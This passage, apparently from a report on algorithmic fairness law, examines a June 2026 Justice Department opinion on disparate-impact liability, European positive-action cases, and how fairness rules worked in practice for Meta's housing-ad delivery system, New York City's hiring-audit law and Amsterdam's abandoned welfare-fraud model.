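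The Supreme Court has not settled the point. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, it said that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an attempt to solve a problem by race-neutral means. In 2024 it declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school that had changed its admissions rules partly to admit a more diverse class, over a dissent by Justice Alito.

Kim's argument is strongest when a change is justified apart from its effect on group outcomes. For example, adding rent-payment records because they identify good borrowers whom the old model missed would be sensible even if nobody had measured a ratio. The argument is much weaker for the simulated hiring model that Lipton and colleagues trained, which selected more women by favoring applicants with long hair. An employer using that model would be sorting people by sex through a proxy and could hardly call the method neutral.

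### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel sides with the opponents in its opinion of June 9, 2026. It reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that can be liable for effects alone is always at risk, and the easiest way to avoid that risk is to adjust decisions until the numbers balance. Its main example is New Haven, which threw out its test results even though it had no real liability to fear.

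The Office goes further than *Ricci*, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it if the purpose was to alter the racial balance. It cites Alito's dissent in the Virginia case, among other authorities. If courts adopted this view, constraining training would become nearly as risky as using separate cutoffs, and choosing a model for its impact ratio would be hard to defend.

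The Office also criticizes measuring results by race. The Uniform Guidelines require a validation study only when a test has an adverse impact, but an employer often cannot know whether its test does without comparing results by race. The Office therefore concludes that the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice.

It would keep disparate-impact claims as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, but would limit them as follows.

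1. Courts should presume that common requirements are related to the job. The list includes aptitude tests, background checks and high-school diplomas, although a diploma requirement was one of the practices that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*.
2. The claimant must show that the specific practice caused the gap, both when filing the case and at trial.
3. The claimant must identify an alternative that serves the employer "just as well", including on cost. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claim fails.

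The third limit would decide most disputes over models. Model X might qualify as an alternative because it earns the same as the present model. The 0.81 model earns 1.3% less, so the lender could keep its 0.714 model without further explanation.

The Office also criticizes the amount of documentation required for validation. It counts 34 "essential" items for a study that correlates test scores with job performance, and between 19 and 25 for the other two kinds of validation. It accepts that statistics can still be evidence of intentional discrimination, and that members of majority groups can also bring disparate-impact claims.

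### Its reach and its critics

Federal agencies generally follow the Office's opinions, and OPM has already rewritten its hiring rules in response to this one. Courts do not have to follow them, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) says such a memorandum "is not law". But workers who complain to the EEOC will probably find it harder to succeed, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. A second opinion, dated June 12, concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, according to the lawyers de Kervor and Levine. If a car lender used group data and said it feared such liability, the government would now dispute that the liability exists.

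On June 29 the EEOC removed another protection by rescinding its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend new actions by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith (DirectEmployers, 2026). The Supreme Court decisions that permit some voluntary plans still stand.

The most detailed reply came on July 1 from a group of former EEOC officials that includes two former chairs, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang. In Husch Blackwell's summary, they make these objections:

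- Since 1964, Title VII has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, so it was never only about motive.
- The Office relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and passes over the majority's own way of reconciling the two kinds of claim.
- It offers no evidence that the established rule pressures employers to decide by race.
- Disparate-impact law is one of the few reasons employers have to check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers.

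The statutory objection is strong, because "no plausible job-relatedness" differs greatly from the statute's "business necessity". The claim about missing evidence is less convincing. *Ricci* shows one city giving in to the pressure, and some hiring vendors rebuild their models until they pass the 0.80 test. Nobody has shown how often employers respond by favouring individuals because of race rather than by finding a better test.

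### A trigger and a hard constraint

The Office never cites the four-fifths provision, so it does not consider whether a threshold that prompts an investigation creates the same pressure as one that a model must meet. The first kind appears to create less pressure, judging by the lender's figures. We again treat the loans as jobs, and assume that a ratio below 0.80 brings a one-in-ten chance of an investigation that costs the employer 100 to answer, even if it wins. Keeping the present model then has an expected cost of 10. Under a hard constraint, the employer would have to withdraw the model and lose the whole profit of 480.

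| Way of reaching 0.80 | Cost | Cheaper than the trigger's 10? | Cheaper than losing 480? | Lawful in hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the 0.81 model | 6 | yes | yes | probably |
| Refuse 75 people in A's second band | 7.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Approve 60 people in B's third band | 30 | no | yes | no |
| Approve 43% of the third band in both groups | 107 | no | yes | probably |

Under the trigger, the employer's cheapest response is to adopt a slightly less profitable model with a smaller disparity, which is what disparate-impact law is meant to encourage. If the search had found no such model, only levelling down would be worth its cost, and the employer might be tempted to disguise it. A hard constraint makes every response worthwhile, even if it is costly or unfair.

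The trigger puts less pressure on employers when a defence costs less. If answering an investigation cost 20 instead of 100, the expected cost would be 2, and the employer would keep its present model. The Office's complaint about the burden of validation is therefore stronger than its claim that the Guidelines are a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". Simpler validation would reduce the pressure and still leave employers a reason to look for better tests. Removing only the 0.80 figure might increase the pressure, because employers above that figure would lose the assurance it now gives them.

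The Office's argument applies more strongly to companies that turn the trigger into a hard constraint in their training code. A company can avoid this by starting an internal review when a model misses the threshold, which may lead to validation.

### European law

European law also separates direct from indirect discrimination, but it handles the conflict through rules on positive action. Direct discrimination by race or sex is unlawful, with limited exceptions. Member states may permit specific measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages, as long as the measures are proportionate.

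The European Court of Justice set limits on preferences for women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men in fields where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because each man received an individual assessment that could override it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule under which a woman could be chosen over a better qualified man.

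By analogy, the lender's approval of 60 people from B's third band resembles *Kalanke*, because people in A with the same chance of repaying would get no loans. A reviewer with real power to make exceptions would bring the policy closer to *Marschall*. If the lender had a fixed number of loans and moved 33 of them from A's second band to B's third, it would prefer weaker applicants to stronger ones, as in *Abrahamsson*.

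For a European company that only measures disparities, the main obstacle is data protection, not discrimination law.

### Records for each use

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported in June that the uncertainty had left employers wondering whether to keep testing. The experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advised against dropping adverse-impact analysis or validation studies. A company should expect both kinds of claimant to ask for its records. A memo that gives "more approvals for B" as the only reason for a change would help a claimant from A, and a memo showing that the company found a better model and ignored it would help a claimant from B. Lawyers can sometimes keep a test confidential, but a company that relies on the test in its defence will usually have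 to disclose it.

- **Measuring results.** Record the purpose of the test, the source of the group data and who could see them. Keep the data away from the people and systems that decide individual cases.
- **Choosing among models.** Add the date of the choice to the record of candidates, to show that it came before any live applicant's score. If an alternative performed equally well with a smaller disparity, say so plainly, because this is the evidence that *Ricci* asks for.
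- **Constraining training.** Explain the fault that the constraint is meant to correct, such as unreliable labels for B. For each input whose weight changed, give its connection to repayment or job performance. Show who gained and who lost within each group, and what the company tried first without a constraint.
- **Separate cutoffs.** In American hiring, no record will make them lawful. In Europe, record the national law that permits the measure, the disadvantage it addresses, the power to make individual exceptions and the date on which the company will review it.

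## What happened when thresholds and audits were imposed

Meta, New York City and Amsterdam have each tried a fairness requirement on working models. A court settlement required Meta to meet numerical limits on who sees housing advertisements. New York City required employers to publish impact ratios but set no minimum ratio. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud and abandoned it after a pilot.

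### Meta's housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms select which people in that audience see the advertisement. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Meta, the federal housing department filed a complaint in August 2018 about how Meta targeted and delivered housing advertisements. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, and a court approved the settlement six days later.

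The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* page puts the civil penalty at $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act then allowed. For a company of Meta's size, the larger burden was its promise to build a Variance Reduction System, which had to keep the people who saw a housing advertisement similar in sex and race to the people eligible to see it. The metric is:

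variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Both shares are based on impressions, the number of times people are shown an advertisement. A group's delivered share is its share of this advertisement's impressions. Its eligible share is its share of all advertising impressions among the target audience on Meta in the past 30 days, so a group that uses Facebook more has a larger eligible share.

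Suppose the hypothetical lender advertises mortgages to groups A and B, each with an eligible share of 50%. Meta shows the advertisement 1,200 times to people in A and 800 times to people in B, so the delivered shares are 60% and 40%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. To remove it, Meta would have to move a tenth of all the impressions from A to B.

This advertisement would meet a limit of 10%, although B saw it only 0.67 times as often as A. A limit of 5% would allow a split of 55% to 45%, which is a ratio of 0.82, so that limit is about as strict as the four-fifths rule for two equal groups. The metric protects small groups much less. If B made up 10% of the eligible audience and nobody in B saw the advertisement, the variance would be only 10%.

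The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements within each limit, so not every advertisement had to meet the limits. The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
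| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets rose in stages. For larger advertisements, the first stage required 72.2% coverage at the 10% limit for race, and Meta reached 77.2%, according to Guidehouse's first report.

### How Meta adjusts the bids

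Each time Meta can show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the advertisement. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the advertisement more or less likely to win.

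Suppose the lender's bid for someone in B is 10, the action rate is 2% and the quality score is 0.05. The total value is 0.25, and the lender loses to a rival whose total value is 0.30. If the system raises the bid by 30%, the total value becomes 0.31 and the lender wins. The system could also narrow the gap by lowering the lender's bids for people in A, but the lender would not win any more auctions for people in B.

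The part of the system that chooses the factor does not receive anyone's race or sex. It uses the latest measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the person to predict which adjustment will narrow the gap. The summary must contain some information about group membership, or the adjustments could not shift the shares.

### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the settlement's independent reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Meta sent it the impression counts for each housing advertisement, broken down by group. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage, and in the 2024 report its figures matched Meta's exactly.

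That match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly on its own counts. Guidehouse also tested Meta's procedures on artificial data representing ten days of advertising, and found that some of Meta's choices affected the results. Meta assigned people to a racial group if BISG, the estimate based on surname and address, gave that group a probability of at least 50%, and a different cutoff changed the coverage. Meta also added random noise to protect privacy, which could raise coverage if more advertisements were just above a limit than just below it. In the real data, Guidehouse found more advertisements just below a limit than just above it. It concluded that the possible errors it could measure in those data added up to less than the margin by which Meta beat its targets.

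Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test advertisements, so it could do little to check the counts themselves. It also received no information about costs. But according to the Justice Department's January 2023 announcement, the settlement required Meta to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, with the court settling disputes.

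### Three loopholes

Imana and colleagues found three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see a housing advertisement.

Counting impressions instead of people can hide unequal delivery. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each account for half of the impressions. If they also each made up half of the eligible audience, the variance by sex would be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting how many different people saw the advertisement.

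The coverage target also gives every advertisement the same weight, so one with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. At the 10% limit for race, Meta could leave 19% of larger advertisements outside the limit, and it could choose the biggest ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used public data on 32,867 political advertisements with about 1.3 billion impressions, assuming that housing advertisements vary in size in a similar way. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. The 5% limit for race exempts 39% of advertisements, and the largest 39% accounted for 90% of impressions.

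The researchers do not say that Meta used this loophole. A regulator could close it by setting a separate coverage target for each size of campaign.

The last loophole is levelling down, which Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also identifies. The targets don't require the total audience to stay the same size, so Meta can reduce variance by showing the ad to fewer people in the better-served group.

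### Experiments with paired advertisements

Imana and colleagues then tested the system from outside by running each advertisement twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Any advertiser can turn it on by declaring that an advertisement is for housing. Meta's rules require real housing advertisements to be declared, so the researchers used six non-housing advertisements, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

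Each audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the tests by race the researchers took Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, then inferred each viewer's race from their location. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. With six advertisements, three audiences, and separate tests for sex and race, they had 36 pairs.

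Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. The system brought it below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of its 18 pairs, so there was little to correct.

This result is somewhat weaker than it looks. Outsiders cannot see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the advertisements that ran with the system on. Those advertisements were bound to be close to this baseline on average. The comparison still shows that the system pulled very different advertisements towards the same racial mix, as it was designed to do.

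The system also made advertising less efficient. On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people for the same budget when the system was on, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Meta passed the cost of compliance on to advertisers, who could not see that it had adjusted their bids.

The hair-product advertisement gives the clearest evidence of levelling down. The researchers expected Meta to show it mostly to Black women, and ran six pairs. In four pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. In one of these, 268 fewer Black people and 36 fewer white people saw the advertisement. In a fifth pair, 221 fewer Black people saw it and only 41 more white people did. Missing an advertisement for a hair product does little harm, but the same adjustment to an advertisement for affordable flats could leave both groups with fewer chances to apply.

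The campaigns were small, and the two halves of each pair went to different people, so competition from other advertisers may have differed too. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### Where the targets did not apply

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues checked the result by running the hair-product advertisement under each label.

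| Declared as | Share of impressions shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance by race fell below 10% when the researchers declared the advertisement as housing, but stayed above 10% when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, about the same as without Meta's system. The test used only one product and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much more strongly where it had a legal target to meet.

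### A cheaper method

Imana and colleagues also split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 comparisons, this method nearly always reached more Black people, white people, women and men than Meta's system did with the same money. The higher cost of Meta's system therefore came from its design, and more equal delivery did not require it.

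Splitting a budget equally does not guarantee equal impressions, and few advertisers know the race of their audience. The researchers suggest that Meta could do the splitting itself, using the estimates of race it already makes. This would be easy to understand, but easier to challenge in an American court, because Meta would be assigning each person to a campaign by estimated race. That is closer to using separate cutoffs than to adjusting bids with a neutral summary.

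### After the settlement

The court's oversight and Meta's obligation to meet the targets were due to end on June 27, 2026. According to the archive ConductAtlas, Meta's policies in August 2026 still required advertisers to identify advertisements in regulated categories and restricted how they could target them. These rules apply to advertisers' choices, so Meta could keep them while relaxing the variance limits, and advertisers could not tell from their own accounts.

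Private lawsuits may take over some of the government's role. PYMNTS describes *ERC v. Meta*, a challenge to the delivery algorithms under state civil-rights and consumer-protection law. The case concerns education advertisements, among others, which the federal settlement left out.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City employers have needed an independent audit, no more than a year old, for each automated tool that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio compares the groups' selection rates or, if the tool produces scores, the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

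If the lender's model were a hiring tool in New York City, its impact ratios of 0.71 for decisions and 0.50 for scores would not break Local Law 144. An employer can be fined under that law for not publishing an audit, but not for a low ratio. The city's general discrimination law still applies, and a different agency enforces it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 with an audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that expects a poor ratio therefore has a reason to decide that its tool is not covered.

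### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. In more than a year of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry survey found that over 98% of them use software to track applicants.

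In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in 13 audits were above 0.80. Both findings can hold because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so a small share of low ones can affect a large share of audits. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because some of the groups are tiny.

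Auditors did not all calculate the impact ratio the same way. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these auditors had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group.

Missing data made the ratios still less informative. In 83% of the audits, some candidates had not given their race or sex, and in several these candidates outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each ratio. For a group with *n* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* applicants of unknown group:

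*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose an employer selects 70% of applicants from group A and 60 of the 100 known applicants from group B, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.86. If another 50 applicants did not state their group and all belonged to B, B's rate could be between 40% and 73%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio between 0.57 and 1.05. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share was 28%.

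The law also allows audits that reveal little about the employer. An auditor may pool data from many companies that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. Four employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to have posted some results from the same analysis. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

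Some companies nevertheless presented the results as proof of fairness. One published a dashboard of results based entirely on test data, all shown in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of candidates, and Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that this auditor had failed. There was no official pass mark, so auditors and vendors could choose their own.

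### Enforcement in New York

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a critical report on the city's consumer department, which enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about such tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

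Relying on complaints is poorly suited to this law because rejected candidates often don't know that a model scored their applications. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a tool, and having the agency publish all audits in one place. They had seen employers post a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024.

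### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a decision caseworkers had been making. The city had strong reason to be careful, because in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of fraud. In 2025, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, working with the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reconstructed what happened with Smart Check.

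The city followed most of the advice researchers give. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, used 15 characteristics of each applicant, and left out sex, age and nationality. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

The city's main fairness test compared how heavily wrongful investigations fell on different groups. This measure suits a model that flags people for fraud, but the city could calculate it only from past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. If the caseworkers had been more suspicious of immigrants, the records would overstate how much of the fraud and error came from immigrants.

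The first version of the model wrongly flagged people from immigrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the past cases in the training data. In the standard form of the method, each case gets this weight:

weight = (share of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated) / (actual share)

Suppose the records contain 500 investigations of immigrants and 500 of other people, and investigators found a problem in 300 of the immigrant cases and 200 of the others. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 250 problem cases. Each problem case among immigrants therefore gets a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, and each one among other people gets 250/200, or 1.25. After weighting, the two groups have the same rate of problems, so the model is less likely to treat signs of an immigrant background as signs of fraud.

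On the historical data, reweighting largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city piloted the model on real applications, while caseworkers continued to handle the cases. Bias reappeared, but now the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports later found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a group the city had not tested.

The way the city trained the model may help explain the reversal. Reweighting corrects a pattern in one set of records, in this case those of people whom caseworkers had decided to investigate. The pilot covered new applicants, who differed from that group, so a correction that was right for the old cases could be too strong for the new ones. The pilot was also short, and some of the change may have been chance. A longer pilot could have separated the two explanations, but the city would have had to keep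 developing a model that had another serious problem. It would have led to more investigations than the caseworkers' judgement did, without being clearly better at finding the cases that deserved one.

In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project. The city had spent about €500,000 on it. Caseworkers continued to choose whom to investigate, but they may be biased as well, and their decisions are harder to test.

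### How the rules shaped the results

| | Meta | New York City | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | variance in impressions | impact ratio | burden of wrongful investigations |
| Number | limits of 10% and 5% for set shares of advertisements | none | none set by law |
| Who checked | a reviewer paid by Meta | auditors hired by employers or vendors | the city, then journalists |
| Consequence of a bad result | breach of a court settlement | bad publicity | the city could cancel the project |
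| What changed | more equal delivery of housing advertisements, at a higher cost per person | few audits, and little sign that employers changed their tools | the model never went into regular use |

Meta was answerable to a court for meeting a numerical target, and it met the target. It had no reason to care about anything the target didn't measure, such as how many people saw an advertisement or what the advertiser paid. A regulator that limited the gap in the hypothetical lender's approval rates should expect the lender to do the same, and should therefore also set a minimum number of approvals for each group. It should also count people and weight large lending programmes more heavily than small ones.

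In New York, an employer with a poor ratio risked more by publishing it than by staying silent. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.80 would probably have made this worse, because a failing employer would have had even more reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool. The city would first have had to stop letting employers make that decision, and to look for missing audits without waiting for complaints.

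Amsterdam made the most drastic decision, which was to stop, although its rule was the least formal. It compared the model with the caseworkers it was meant to replace, on real applications, before anyone's benefits depended on it. Stopping was also much easier for the city than it would have been for Meta, whose income depends on the system under review, or for an employer that had already rebuilt its hiring around a vendor's tool. A company that wants to be as free to stop should run its pilot before it signs a long contract or dismisses the staff who now make the decisions.
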